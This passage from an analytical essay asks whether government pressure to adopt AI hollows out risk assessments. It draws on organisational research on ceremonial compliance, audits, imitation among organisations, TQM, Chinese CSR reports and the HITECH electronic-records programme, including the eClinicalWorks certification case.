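B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on deployment and on testing, respectively. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of testing effort lost for each extra unit of deployment effort, so extra deployment has to be worth more than the testing it displaces. But C₁₂ can also be negative, which means that doing one task makes the other easier. For example, a team that has built a realistic test environment and can withdraw a bad version within minutes will find both testing and releasing easier. Rewarding deployment would then increase testing. Adoption pressure could therefore weaken or strengthen assessment, depending on whether the two tasks compete for the same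 hours or share the same tools.

Few officials earn a bonus for deploying AI, but budgets, promotions and monthly reports to a deputy secretary can give them the same incentive. Speed is much easier to measure than the quality of a test, because a year without accidents may mean the tests were good or the office was lucky.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest ways to protect the part of a job that nobody can measure. The employer can weaken the bonus, restrict competing activities, or split the job, giving one person the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another the rest. An agency that did not hold its testers to deployment targets would be following this advice. M-25-21 moves away from that advice by encouraging agencies to let the official accountable for a programme's results also accept the AI's risks.

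They also found that strong rewards are safer when workers own the asset that might suffer. A fast-food franchisee keeps at least 90 per cent of sales but also loses out if the restaurant runs down, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit incentive. A project leader who reports deployment speed every month, then hands the system to another unit, has an incentive something like the franchisee's but no stake in what happens to the system afterwards.

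*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) describes effort moving this way in a real organisation, an international development charity. Its British head office, worried about donors, introduced "beneficiary statistics", a count of the people its projects reached. The Asian office cut back on small, locally tailored projects and avoided advocacy, whose beneficiaries are hard to count. Instead, it repeated projects that produced large numbers. The number of toilets rose, but there was hardly any evidence that local people became healthier. "In the books it's a success story," the director for Asian operations said, before calling it a failure. This is one charity with no comparison group, and the pressure came from donors, not government. Still, the case shows why a head office might not notice the damage, since the only figures it collected were improving.

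### An illustration with invented numbers

A hypothetical office has 1,000 staff hours. Deploying one AI system takes 100 hours and a real assessment takes another 200, so the office can manage three systems. A paper assessment, in which someone fills in the form without testing anything, takes 20 hours, so the office can manage eight. Each deployed system earns the office 10 points of credit with its superiors, for a total of 30 with real assessments and 80 with paper ones. If someone exposes the paper assessments, the office loses 200 points.

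If p is the chance of exposure, the paper route gives the office more points on average when 80 − 200p is more than 30, which means p is below 25%. Suppose the government doubles the reward to 20 points per system. The paper route is then better for the office when 160 − 200p is more than 60, so the office gains by cheating whenever p is below 50%, even though its staff are no less honest or skilled than before.

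| What changes | Real assessments | Paper assessments | Paper route pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 systems, 30 points | 8 systems, 80 points | 25% |
| Reward per system doubles | 3 systems, 60 points | 8 systems, 160 points | 50% |
| Loss from exposure doubles | 3 systems, 30 points | 8 systems, 80 points | 12.5% |
| Shared methods halve the time for a real assessment | 5 systems, 50 points | 8 systems, 80 points | 15% |
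| Staff hours rise to 2,400 and superiors want only eight systems | 8 systems, 80 points | 8 systems, 80 points | It never pays |
| Staff hours rise to 2,400 and superiors want as many systems as possible | 8 systems, 80 points | 20 systems, 200 points | 60% |

Extra staff remove the conflict only if the superiors want a limited number of systems. With 2,400 hours, the office can properly assess all eight systems that it could previously assess only on paper. But if every additional system earns credit, the office could use the same hours to assess twenty on paper, and it would be more tempted to do so than it was at the start. A government that funds more reviewers while raising its adoption target could easily end up with worse assessments.

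The 25% is the chance that anyone exposes the office. If inspectors checked each of the eight assessments independently, a 3.5% chance of exposure on each would give about a 25% chance overall. So fairly rare inspections could be enough, provided the inspectors can tell a paper assessment from a real one.

The illustration leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. First, real assessments sometimes stop a system. If testing blocks one of the three, the real route earns only 20 points and the threshold rises to 30%, so an honest office is at its greatest disadvantage when its assessments work. Second, untested systems can fail in public. If two of the eight do, and each failure loses the office 40 points, the paper route earns nothing even if no inspector visits. Managers who will suffer the consequences of a failure therefore have their own reason to test.

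This arithmetic doesn't apply where an authority can lawfully waive the test, as the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can. With a waiver, the office saves the 200 hours without running a sham test that someone could expose.

### Vague duties that become empty ones

An office whose risk assessment is exposed as a formality loses something only if a court, regulator or inspector treats that as a failure. Research on American employment law suggests that they may not.

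*Organizations and Law*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, summarises the 1992 article in which the sociologist Lauren Edelman began this line of work. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what it meant and measure their own compliance. They set up personnel offices, introduced training and wrote policies. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) argued that courts came to condone such policies without examining whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to write the standard that judges applied to them. She called this the endogeneity of law, because part of the law's meaning comes from the organisations it is supposed to govern.

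Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, expected the same to happen to AI. An algorithmic impact assessment requires a system's creator to examine its possible social harms before using it and to document decisions along the way. Lawmakers have to leave this duty somewhat open because only the creator has the information to carry it out, so firms can interpret it in whatever way least disrupts their plans.

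Selbst finds a precedent in environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 set ambitious but general goals for protecting nature, and the US Supreme Court later held that the duties it imposed were essentially procedural. An agency could still go ahead with a project if it had properly studied the damage the project would do. M-25-21 is partly similar because an official may overrule the reviewer, but agencies must stop using high-impact AI if they cannot properly mitigate its risks.

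Even an honest assessor has to decide what to look for. Metcalf et al. (2021) argue that people contest what counts as an adequate assessment and when it should happen, and that the answers depend on who has power over whom. They also worry that the "impacts" recorded on a form can diverge from the harms people actually suffer. For example, an agency might carefully record how often its benefits tool is wrong but not ask what happens to a claimant who cannot reach a human being.

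Selbst's remedy is to write minimum outcomes into the law and leave flexibility above them. Concrete standards are easy to check and hard to reinterpret. But they can also encourage firms to do only the minimum and to see the regulator as an opponent, which is a problem if the regulator depends on their cooperation.

Selbst wrote about private firms and said public bodies need a separate analysis. An agency has no shareholders, though it may still bend a duty to fit its main mission. More importantly, compliance can become empty without any pressure to adopt AI, just as Edelman's employers produced empty compliance without an order to hire faster. Pressure might still affect how officials interpret unclear rules. If the head of the department wants AI quickly, they will probably settle on the reading that lets them proceed.

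### Auditors who read the form

The accounting scholar Michael Power doubted that outside audits were the answer to empty compliance. In *The Audit Society*, he described how auditing spread from finance to medicine, technology, teaching and the environment, and argued that people were demanding more of audits than audits could deliver. *The Internal Control Explosion*, a journal article on the controls that organisations apply to themselves, summarises how, as auditing spread, auditors also moved from examining outcomes to examining an organisation's own procedures. An auditor who reviews an agency's AI this way checks whether the agency has a testing policy, whether the right person signed the form, and whether the form is dated before the launch, but does not run the AI.

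Auditors have good reason to work like this, because they cannot repeat everything an organisation did, and sound procedures should usually produce sound results. But auditors can confirm that a procedure exists far more easily than that it works, and Power reported much confusion about what effective internal controls are. In the illustration, auditors who only read forms would catch an office that filed no assessment but miss one that filed eight sham ones. More audits of this kind would hardly raise the chance of exposing a sham, and offices would learn what a satisfactory form looks like.

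Maltby rejects Power's account in the title of *There Is No Such Thing as Audit Society*, though she acknowledges that "audit society" and "audit explosion" had caught on extraordinarily well for terms from an academic paper about audit. AI also differs from most of the things Power wrote about, because an auditor with access to an AI system can rerun the agency's tests or try her own cases, often at little expense, whereas an inspector cannot observe last year's lessons again. The audit critique therefore applies to AI mainly where auditors lack the skill to run such tests or lack access to the system, for instance because the vendor's contract does not grant it.

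### Copying a neighbour's confidence

Mimetic pressure, the pull to copy peers that seem successful, can also weaken assessment, because an organisation that copies a peer's purchase may assume the peer tested the product. Suppose one hospital buys an AI triage tool because the vendor's figures look good. A second hospital sees the first using the tool and assumes that someone there checked it. A third sees two satisfied users. To the sixth hospital, five purchases look like five successful tests, although no hospital has tested the tool. Each hospital's reasoning is fairly sensible, since testing is expensive and a respected neighbour's choice is usually some evidence of quality.

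State pressure makes a hospital's purchase of an AI tool less informative to outsiders. An unprompted purchase suggests that somebody at the hospital thought the tool worth having, but a purchase ordered by a ministry shows only that the hospital obeyed. Outsiders who don't know about the order, or forget to allow for it, will treat the purchase as evidence that the tool is safe. Adoption pressure can then weaken checks in hospitals that no ministry instructed.

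Hospitals could copy one another's tests of an AI tool instead of one another's confidence in it. A hospital that published its results would save the next one much of the work, although the next one would still have to check the tool on its own patients. Selbst makes a related point about firms. Edelman's work suggests that organisations copy hollow compliance from one another, but the same processes could spread serious assessment if the leading firms practised it. Much therefore depends on which organisations a government holds up as examples, because praising the fastest adopters will teach others to adopt quickly.

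### How pressure might leave checks intact, or improve them

Some mandates bring resources that careful assessment needs. American agencies had to appoint chief AI officers, which gave them a named person to blame if an assessment turned out to be worthless. A central office can also write templates and share test methods. In the illustration, halving the time for a real assessment lowers the threshold from 25% to 15%. But a template speeds up paper assessments too. If it cut the time for those from 20 hours to 5 as well, the office could complete paper assessments for nine systems and the threshold would be 20%.

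Adoption orders may also bring hidden uses into the open. If caseworkers already paste claimants' letters into a chatbot without telling anyone, their agency is not checking that use, so an official rollout with even a modest assessment would be an improvement.

Ceremonial structures can become substantive once somebody works in them. Selbst cites Edelman's own qualification that compliance professionals who are committed to a law's aims can make symbolic structures more effective. He also cites interviews in which Madaio and colleagues found that AI fairness work in companies often came from passionate individuals acting without a formal process. For example, an agency might hire a risk assessor mainly to satisfy a rule. She may have colleagues in other agencies who do the job properly, and her written warnings would make it awkward for a manager to claim later that nobody knew. A mandate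 might therefore look ceremonial after one year but substantive after five. The agency could still lose this gain by cutting a few posts.

Some organisations do more than the law requires. Pulp mills, for example, have spent heavily on reducing bad smells when no law obliged them to. Selbst also describes research on American trucking, which found little social pressure for better environmental performance in highly competitive markets, but more voluntary effort by companies with large fleets and well-known names. By analogy, a famous teaching hospital has more to lose from a scandal than an obscure county office, and might test AI more carefully under the same order.

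Organisations can also resist pressure. Christine Oliver's *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991), the standard account of how they do so, lists five responses to a demand: acquiescing, compromising, avoiding it, defying it, or trying to change it. An agency could negotiate a later deadline, confine the AI to trivial tasks, or persuade the ministry that the target makes no sense. None of these needs to weaken a risk assessment, though an agency that is good at avoiding adoption orders is probably also good at avoiding safety rules.

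Ramoglou and colleagues suggest that governments sometimes do not want full obedience. In what they call "the institutional game", policymakers promote a practice in public while silently expecting organisations to adopt it only for show. Adopting a practice this way can protect an organisation from a bad idea. The charity in their example would have done better to report its beneficiary statistics and carry on with its old projects. They were writing about metrics and audits, and explicitly excluded practices that express ethical commitments, so their argument does not support safety checks done only for show. The argument fits adoption targets better, because a mayor who announces an AI service and never switches it on may have done all that his superiors expected.

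Ramoglou and colleagues call it an institutional accident when someone fails to realise that a target isn't meant literally. A county office, for example, might take the target at face value and let the tool decide real cases. If this is common, the most poorly assessed systems in real use may be far from the capital, where officials know least about what their superiors really want.

### Could more regulation mean less control?

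Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, proposes that pressure from the opposite side, the regulation of AI, may also weaken organisations' control over their systems. The paper, published in June 2026, separates governance formalisation, meaning visible committees, policies and roles, from governance control, meaning the actual ability to change or stop a system. Frimpong argues that regulation expands the formal side while four mechanisms wear away the control:

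- Authority fragments among legal, compliance, security, audit and technical departments.
- Organisations create committees and ethics roles that can advise but cannot veto.
- Control passes to vendors, whose models may change in ways the customer does not see.
- Intervention slows down, because people with overlapping duties and a fear of liability hesitate to act.

Frimpong gives the example of an AI system for deciding on loans. The technology team runs the infrastructure, lawyers manage liability, compliance staff interpret the rules, and managers act on the results. If the system starts refusing good applicants, each group has some authority, but perhaps none can switch it off alone. This goes further than decoupling, because the formal structure itself causes harm.

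Frimpong's paper is conceptual and does not test its hypothesis. Frimpong calls for systematic tests in banking, healthcare, public administration and other sectors, but some of the paper's six propositions would be hard to test as they stand. One is that organisations with extensive formal governance and little concentrated authority are more likely to experience inversion, which is close to the definition of inversion. Causation could also run the other way, because regulators tend to write the most rules for sectors where failures are serious and control is already difficult. Adoption pressure may cause some of the vendor dependence that Frimpong attributes to regulation, because an agency in a hurry to adopt AI will usually buy a system rather than build one.

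Frimpong denies arguing against regulation and recommends concentrated veto power, technical access and independent audits. A board that waives tests provides none of these, so the hypothesis does not clearly support Hegseth's campaign against blockers, even though fewer layers of approval could mean faster intervention.

### Predictions that records can check

The arguments above imply different patterns in what organisations file, test and switch off. Six of them are specific enough to look for.

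1. Reclassifications and exemptions should bunch up before deadlines, because taking a system out of the rules saves more hours than any shortcut within them. Bunching alone is weak evidence, since people do most paperwork late. A stronger sign is a one-way flow out of the high-impact category among systems that nobody has changed. A manager who redesigns a tool so that it no longer drives the decision has done what the rule intended.

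2. Forms should be complete and the testing behind them thin. If symbolic compliance is at work, assessments will have every box filled and every signature in place, but few test results, or only the vendor's. Plain neglect would more often leave forms missing or late. A shortage of skilled staff could produce the same full forms and thin tests, so the offices compared need to have similar staff.

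3. Assessments should be better where outsiders verify them, especially if the outsiders rerun tests instead of reading forms. If offices lack only the skill to test, an inspector will find more faults, but the next assessment will be little better unless someone also trains the staff. The outsiders need independence as well. Selbst warns that assessors whom firms pay may become too friendly to them.

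4. Late adopters should test less than early ones and justify their purchases by naming other users. The same fault should then turn up in many organisations at about the same time.

5. If mandates strengthen assessment, organisations that received money and staff along with the order should delay, alter or reject more systems as the years pass. A well-staffed process that has approved every system for five years is probably ceremonial, unless the agency filters out bad proposals earlier.

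6. If Frimpong is right, organisations should take longer to switch off a faulty system after new rules add committees and approvals. If formal structures are merely idle, the time should stay about the same.

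## How earlier management practices spread and were used

Research on the idea that late adopters look less closely at a practice than early ones began with city governments. In the late nineteenth century, American reformers campaigned for civil service rules, under which a city would hire and promote staff by examination instead of giving jobs to supporters of the winning party. A few states, including New York and Massachusetts, ordered their cities to adopt the rules, but most left the choice to each city. The sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker used this difference in *Institutional sources of change in the formal structure of organizations* (1983) to compare adoption under orders with adoption by choice.

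### Cities under orders and cities with a choice

Tolbert and Zucker traced when 167 cities adopted civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. Where the state required the rules, they spread quickly, and a city's characteristics made little difference. Elsewhere they spread over decades, and a city's size and social make-up helped to predict adoption at first but predicted very little in later years. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the early cities adopted the rules to solve a problem of their own, while later ones did so because people had come to expect such rules of a respectable city.

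Cities that adopted early were partly trying to solve a political problem. According to Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, reformers often came from elite families who had lost access to local office when immigrant-dominated party machines took over. A city may therefore have adopted early because a displaced upper class wanted its influence back, not because its services were badly run.

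The finding about cities under orders matters most for AI, because organisations under such orders adopt something whether or not they need it. If a ministry orders every county office to use AI, offices with no suitable task will get it too, and they will have no obvious standard for judging whether it works. But Tolbert and Zucker measured when each city adopted the rules, not how strictly it examined its clerks. In their 1994 paper, they wrote that research had not yet established "whether structure is regularly decoupled from the internal functioning of the organization".

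At least one imposed reform, the Pendleton Act of 1883, did change the work. The Act shielded federal officials from political interference and reached different post offices at different times. Aneja and Xu (2023), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, used this staggered timing and postal records from more than 2,300 cities between 1875 and 1905. They found that the reform reduced delivery errors and raised productivity, most of all in election years, when it prevented much of the usual staff turnover.

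So coercion alone does not make a reform ceremonial. The postal reform had two advantages that AI risk assessments usually lack. Anyone who receives a neighbour's letter notices the mistake, but a job applicant wrongly marked down by an AI tool may never find out. The reform also took a power away from politicians, whereas a rule requiring risk assessments gives busy staff extra work.

Tolbert and Zucker's conclusion about late adopters is less secure, because they inferred motives when city characteristics stopped predicting adoption. *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?* followed merit systems in 252 cities from 1900 to 1940 and found that state and city factors largely determined when and where reform occurred. These factors included a city's right to govern itself, how it elected its officials, its size and its share of foreign-born residents. If politics still explains much of the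 later spread, the wish to look respectable explains less of it than Tolbert and Zucker concluded.

Falling adoption costs could also produce the pattern that Tolbert and Zucker found. Suppose civil service rules save a big city $10,000 a year and a small town $1,000, but cost either one $5,000 a year to run. Only the big city adopts them. Then a reform league publishes model rules and examination papers, the cost falls to $500, and the town adopts them too. Size would predict adoption at first but not later, even though both places adopted the rules to save money. The Chinese districts that connected DeepSeek's free model could be like the small town, because even a district with little need for it might have expected a small benefit to cover the cost.

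### Quality programmes in American hospitals

Total quality management (TQM), a set of methods for reducing errors and improving performance, spread from manufacturing to hospitals in the late 1980s and early 1990s. TQM is more closely related to safety than civil service rules are, because a hospital that takes it seriously will look for the causes of its own mistakes. *Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) combines survey answers and archival records from over 2,700 US hospitals to examine how they used TQM.

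Besides recording whether a hospital had a quality programme, the study measured conformity, meaning how closely the hospital's quality practices matched the normal pattern among other adopters. For instance, if most adopters train all their staff, form improvement teams and survey patients, a hospital that does the same will score high. A hospital that skips the survey and tracks medication errors on each ward, because those are its main problem, will score lower. The score therefore shows how much a hospital's practices resemble those of other adopters, but not how well it carries them out.

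Early adopters tended to tailor TQM to gain efficiency, while later ones tended to take the standard form and gained legitimacy. Connections between hospitals also mattered. According to AcaWiki's *Customization or conformity?*, an online summary of the article, Westphal and his colleagues expected that having many alliance partners that had already adopted TQM would lead an early adopter to conform less and a late adopter to conform more. A plausible reason is that partners exchange advice about what works in the early years but later mostly pass on the accepted version. The summary also lists their prediction that conformity would go with lower efficiency, and reports strong support for the overall framework.

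The researchers judged hospitals' legitimacy by ratings from a national accreditation organisation, according to Staw and Epstein's *What Bandwagons Bring* (2000). Staw and Epstein objected that hospitals have little choice about following accepted practice, because accreditors can punish them severely if they do not. An accreditor that looks for the standard programme will rate hospitals higher for having it. Conforming can also win approval without an accreditor's checklist. Staw and Epstein describe a 1996 study by Deephouse in which Minnesota banks that allocated their assets much as other banks did won more approval from regulators and the press.

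Government reviewers of AI might reward similarity in the same way. An agency whose impact assessment looks like other agencies' will probably get fewer questions than one whose staff designed their own test for an unusual risk. If so, reviewers would discourage the kind of tailoring that made TQM useful to the hospitals that adopted it early.

The later hospitals may have been just as safe despite the loss of efficiency. A standard procedure can protect patients by preventing staff from skipping tedious steps, which may take more time. A hospital that tailors its programme might drop whatever annoys its senior doctors. Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010) studied how organisations adapt practices as they spread, partly to suit local conditions. From outside, such adaptation can look much like evasion, so researchers need to know what a hospital changed and why.

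### Can timing reveal motive?

In *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion*, Kennedy and Fiss (2009) returned to American hospitals and TQM and found that early and late adopters alike had both economic and social motives. This disputes the view that early adopters want results and late ones want approval. The two groups differed more clearly in how they saw the decision, with early adopters tending to see a chance to gain and later ones worrying more about what they would lose by not adopting.

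A good programme can both save a hospital money and win it admiration. The hospital may even run the programme better because it cares about its reputation and expects visitors. Evidence that a mayor adopted AI to please Beijing is therefore weak evidence that his staff tested it badly, although it does suggest that he would have found it awkward to cancel.

In Turkey, the usual order was reversed. Özen and Önder (2020), in *Distinctive context, divergent pattern*, studied how TQM spread among large industrial companies, using archives for 1985 to 1999 and a questionnaire that 176 companies answered. They defined the elite by its ties to the state's national development project and identified it through the industrialists who founded the country's leading business association. Companies the elite controlled adopted TQM earlier than others, reported stronger concerns about their standing with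 government and the public, and were more likely to enter a prestigious quality contest.

Özen and Önder explain this by where TQM came from. By the time it reached Turkey, foreign books had already codified it, and the elite presented Western methods as a way for the country to catch up. Adopting TQM therefore brought prestige from the start, even before many companies had done so. Governments now promote AI in similar terms, as a race that the nation must not lose. Where they do, the organisations closest to the government may adopt AI first, and a researcher who assumes that early adopters have practical reasons would then misread their motives. But Özen and Önder studied why and when companies adopted TQM, so their findings do not show that the elite companies ran it any worse.

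How much it matters who adopted TQM first also depends on how well TQM worked. *Total quality management* (1995), a review of research on hospitals, found little evidence for advocates' claims about TQM's effects on costs, customer satisfaction and competitiveness. If even careful hospitals gained little, the hospitals that merely copied them missed few benefits. Advanced AI is different because some systems are very capable, and a poorly checked one can do a lot of good or harm.

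### What firms gained from being in fashion

Staw and Epstein examined what 100 of the largest US industrial companies gained from TQM, work teams and employee empowerment, popular management techniques that no government was pushing. They counted the newspaper and magazine articles that linked each company with the techniques and adjusted the count for the company's size. They also calculated what share of the company's press coverage these articles made up. To find out which companies had actually adopted TQM, they used data collected by George Easton and Sherry Jarrell.

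Easton and Jarrell started with 207 firms whose annual reports and other public records suggested that they had a quality programme. Fourteen declined to take part, and 17 turned out to have no total quality management system when the researchers tried to arrange interviews. Easton, a former senior examiner for a national quality award, interviewed a senior manager at each of the remaining firms, and the researchers dropped 53 more because their efforts were inadequate. So 70 of the 193 firms that did not decline, or 36 per cent, lacked the serious programme that their public image implied. This is a useful early measure of the kind of exaggeration now called AI washing. However, it covers only firms that had advertised a programme, and interviews with the managers in charge of quality may have made the programmes look better than they were.

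Staw and Epstein found no lasting effect of management techniques on profitability. Companies with a larger share of their 1994 press coverage about quality did slightly worse in 1995, but neither techniques from 1990, 1991 or 1992 nor real TQM programmes predicted any change in performance by 1995. With 100 companies, the test could easily have missed a moderate gain. The estimate for TQM is compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of about half a standard deviation, and a gain that large would matter a great deal to a company.

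Easton and Jarrell (1998) reached a more favourable conclusion about the firms they studied in *The Effects of Total Quality Management on Corporate Performance*. They compared each firm's results with an estimate of how it would have done without TQM, and found that profits and share returns improved, especially in firms with more advanced programmes. So a management practice can be a fad and still help the firms that carry it out seriously.

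The effects on reputation were easier to see. Staw and Epstein used *Fortune* magazine's annual survey, in which executives, directors and financial analysts rate companies. Between 1991 and 1995, firms with real TQM programmes gained about 0.35 points over the others, after allowing for size, performance and earlier reputation. This was a substantial gain, since most firms' ratings lay within a point of the average. Press coverage linking a firm to TQM also improved its reputation, separately from the effect of the programme itself, so a company could gain from the coverage alone.

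Chief executives also received higher salaries and bonuses when newspapers associated their companies with the techniques, although profitability generally had no effect on this pay. The techniques did not affect stock options and other long-term pay. Staw and Epstein controlled for many other influences, but an excellent publicity department might have won a company both the articles and the admiration.

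These companies followed fashion without a government order. Executives today may expect similar rewards for announcing AI, so some organisations under government pressure would have announced AI projects anyway. A researcher who studies only organisations under pressure would attribute all of their AI projects to the government.

### When the state wants a report

Chinese companies' social responsibility reports are a closer parallel to risk assessments, because the state wanted companies to describe their own conduct. In the 2000s the Chinese government began to signal that companies should take on social responsibilities, such as protecting the environment, and publish reports on them. The number of companies publishing these reports rose from one in 2006 to 1,722 in 2012, according to consultancy figures cited in Dialogue Earth's *Environmental reporting in China still likely to be greenwash*.

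Marquis and Qian (2014), in *Corporate Social Responsibility Reporting in China*, studied which of roughly 1,600 listed companies issued social responsibility reports from 2006 to 2009 and whether those reports reflected real activity. Companies' dependence on the government, for example through state ownership or executives who sat on political councils, helped to explain which ones reported. Companies that officials were more likely to monitor tended to write more substantive reports. Dialogue Earth stated the result more strongly, saying that only monitored firms produced substantive reports and that other firms' reports were mainly symbolic.

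If that is right, pressure to report makes reports empty only when no one checks them, which matches the earlier calculation about the chance of exposure. But monitoring varied with a company's ties to the bureaucracy and with how developed the regional government's institutions were. Companies in well-governed regions may also find it easier to hire people who know how to measure pollution, so some of the effect that Marquis and Qian attribute to monitoring could be an effect of skill.

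Government demands can also conflict. Beijing wanted the reports, but some provincial leaders cared much more about economic growth, which environmental or social spending might slow. Luo, Wang and Zhang (2017), in *Whose Call to Answer*, studied how companies responded to both demands. In provinces that gave growth a low priority, large companies with links to the central government issued reports sooner and wrote better ones. In provinces that gave growth a high priority, similar companies still reported early, but their reports were worse, according to a summary by HKUST, a university in Hong Kong. These companies appear to have reported early to satisfy Beijing and put little effort into the reports to satisfy the province.

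This is the closest of these studies to the question about AI, since companies faced one demand for a safeguard and another for growth. On average, the timing of reports hardly differed between the two kinds of province. The damage from the push for growth appeared only in the reports' quality, so a researcher who checked only their number and dates would have missed it. A count of AI impact assessments that agencies filed on time would also miss differences in quality.

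Organisations can adopt a standard symbolically even when an outside body certifies them. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires a facility to set up procedures for identifying and reducing its environmental effects but does not set a limit on how much it may pollute. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, found that certified facilities that implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than those that did not. Both groups had been audited, so "monitoring" in Marquis and Qian's sense may require more than periodic visits from a body the company pays.

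### How far the findings carry over to AI

The studies cover both practices that organisations were supposed to adopt, such as civil service rules and quality programmes, and ways of vouching for conduct, such as social responsibility reports and environmental certificates. AI resembles the first group, and risk assessments resemble the second. The research on civil service rules and quality programmes can help predict which offices will buy AI and why. It provides little evidence on how well they will check it, because Tolbert and Zucker did not measure how carefully a city evaluated merit examinations before adopting them. The evidence on reports and certificates is more relevant to safety checks, and it points mainly to the importance of monitoring.

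Researchers also mostly measured dates of adoption, resemblance to other organisations, profits and reputation, rather than safety. Aneja and Xu's delivery errors come closest to a count of faults, but those errors hurt no one. A hospital whose quality programme becomes a formality loses some meeting time and a consultant's fee, and its patients get roughly the same care as before, but if its check on an AI triage tool becomes a formality, the tool may send home a patient who needs care. Better evidence on harm comes from other changes that governments mandated or paid for, where researchers did measure the effects on safety.

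Adoption timing is also harder to interpret for AI. Civil service rules took half a century to spread through American cities, long enough for early experience to influence later decisions. Local governments across China connected DeepSeek's model within weeks. An office that did so in the fifth week had learned little more than one that did so in the first, so adopting later mostly reflected slower procurement. Over longer periods, late adopters of AI often get a better system. An agency that waited two years may have bought a more reliable model but tested it less, and a researcher can't tell from the timing alone which effect was larger.

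AI also changes how hospitals can tailor a practice. The early hospitals could alter their quality routines freely because the routines were largely what their own staff did. A hospital that buys an AI tool may be unable to alter the model, but it can choose which patients to use the tool on, set the threshold for an alert, and test the tool on its own records. Researchers repeating the conformity study should therefore compare hospitals' tests and settings, since the number of hospitals with identical software may reflect the vendor's market share more than imitation.

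In 1994, Tolbert and Zucker could not see how a structure that reassures people because they think it leads to action could keep its symbolic value once everyone knows that it doesn't. Any theory of empty assessments faces the same problem. For AI, one answer might be that the people who feel reassured don't know the assessment is empty. For example, an engineer might know that nobody tested the system, while a minister sees a signed form. This could last for years if nobody tells the minister, but a single public failure could end it and might then discredit the honest forms along with the empty ones.

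Researchers could repeat Luo, Wang and Zhang's design for AI with few changes. Chinese provinces differ in how hard they push AI adoption, just as they differed in how hard they pushed growth. Researchers could compare similar hospitals or agencies across provinces, recording the dates of their assessments and scoring their quality. They would need to read the test results and find the assessments, which organisations in China rarely publish.

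## Safety results when governments paid for or required adoption

American hospitals bought electronic health records after Congress offered them money. Ontario's hospitals adopted surgical checklists as a ministry prepared to publish how often each hospital used them, and Chinese provinces reported fewer accidental deaths once their leaders' promotions depended on doing so. Researchers later examined what happened to safety in all three cases.

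The American case most resembles a government push for AI, because hospitals took public money to install complicated software that influences treatment. Ontario required a checklist, which is itself a safety tool, so its case can show how a mandate might turn a safeguard into a formality, but not how adopting a risky technology might displace safeguards. China's targets involved no new technology, but they show how officials may treat safety figures when their careers depend on them.

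### Paying hospitals to go electronic

Under the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009, the federal government paid more than $30 billion to hospitals, clinics and doctors who adopted electronic records, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026). Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, still pays a hospital less if it cannot show "meaningful use" of certified software, according to CMS's *Supporting Statement*.

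The money depended on both the software company and the hospital. The company attested, or formally stated, that its product met federal criteria, and the product had to pass tests by a government-approved certifying body. The hospital then had to show that it used the product in prescribed ways, such as recording particular patient data and using tools that support clinical decisions. It did this partly by submitting data and partly by attesting that it had done what the rules required.

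The programme succeeded in spreading the software. Only 33% of hospitals had computerised ordering of drugs and tests in 2010, but 96% of those that answered a later survey had it, according to Health Data Management's *CPOE use nearly universal, but hospitals at risk for drug errors*. This software can prevent serious harm by checking each prescription against the patient's allergies, other medicines and test results, and warning the doctor of dangers. At one Boston hospital, computerised ordering cut serious medication errors from 10.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 patient-days, according to a study cited in Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026).

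But hospitals customise the software heavily and choose which warnings to switch on. Certifiers tested each company's product before any hospital installed it. They did not assess these local choices, because checking every hospital's system would have been a huge job. The programme also required testing in real use, but Co and colleagues write that those evaluations "were never effective". In practice, the government paid for systems that no certifier had tested in the form doctors used.

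### Sixteen drug codes

The US government alleged that eClinicalWorks, one of the country's largest vendors of health record software, cheated on the certification test that came before installation. Certified software had to be able to retrieve any drug code from a complete standard database. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the government alleged that the company instead typed the 16 codes required for the test directly into its program. It also alleged that the software sometimes failed to record orders for scans reliably or to check for drug interactions, and that the company had paid customers to promote it.

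The company, three founders and three other employees settled in 2017 for $155 million. The government alleged that the company had caused doctors to submit false claims, because their payments depended on a certificate that the product did not deserve. No court determined liability, so these remain allegations.

The subsidy gave vendors a strong motive to cheat, because customers could not collect federal money for an uncertified product. This case involves only one company, so it doesn't show how many others did the same. An independent certifier tested the product, but the company evidently knew which codes would come up. An AI vendor that learned which test cases an agency planned to use could cheat similarly by training its model on them.

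The whistleblower was Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City's health care access agency, and he received about $30 million of the settlement. American law lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over false claims and keep a share of what it recovers. In the earlier illustration, an office's temptation to file sham assessments depended on its chance of exposure, and a reward like this raises that chance without extra inspectors.

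The settlement, reached eight years into the programme, also required the company to tell customers promptly about safety problems and to hire an outside organisation to review its software quality for five years. Healthcare Dive quoted a lawyer at the whistleblower's firm who said the government had never before held a records vendor accountable for failing federal standards.

### What the warnings caught

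The best evidence on how the software performed in hospitals comes from a test the government did not require. The Leapfrog Group, which rates hospitals and urges employers to use the ratings, includes the test in a voluntary annual survey. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed ten years of results from 2,314 hospitals.

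Hospital staff enter fictitious patients into the system they use for real ones. A clinician then orders drugs that would harm these patients and records whether the computer warns against the order or blocks it. Almost all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. The designers added harmless orders to catch hospitals that report warnings on every order, and set a six-hour time limit.

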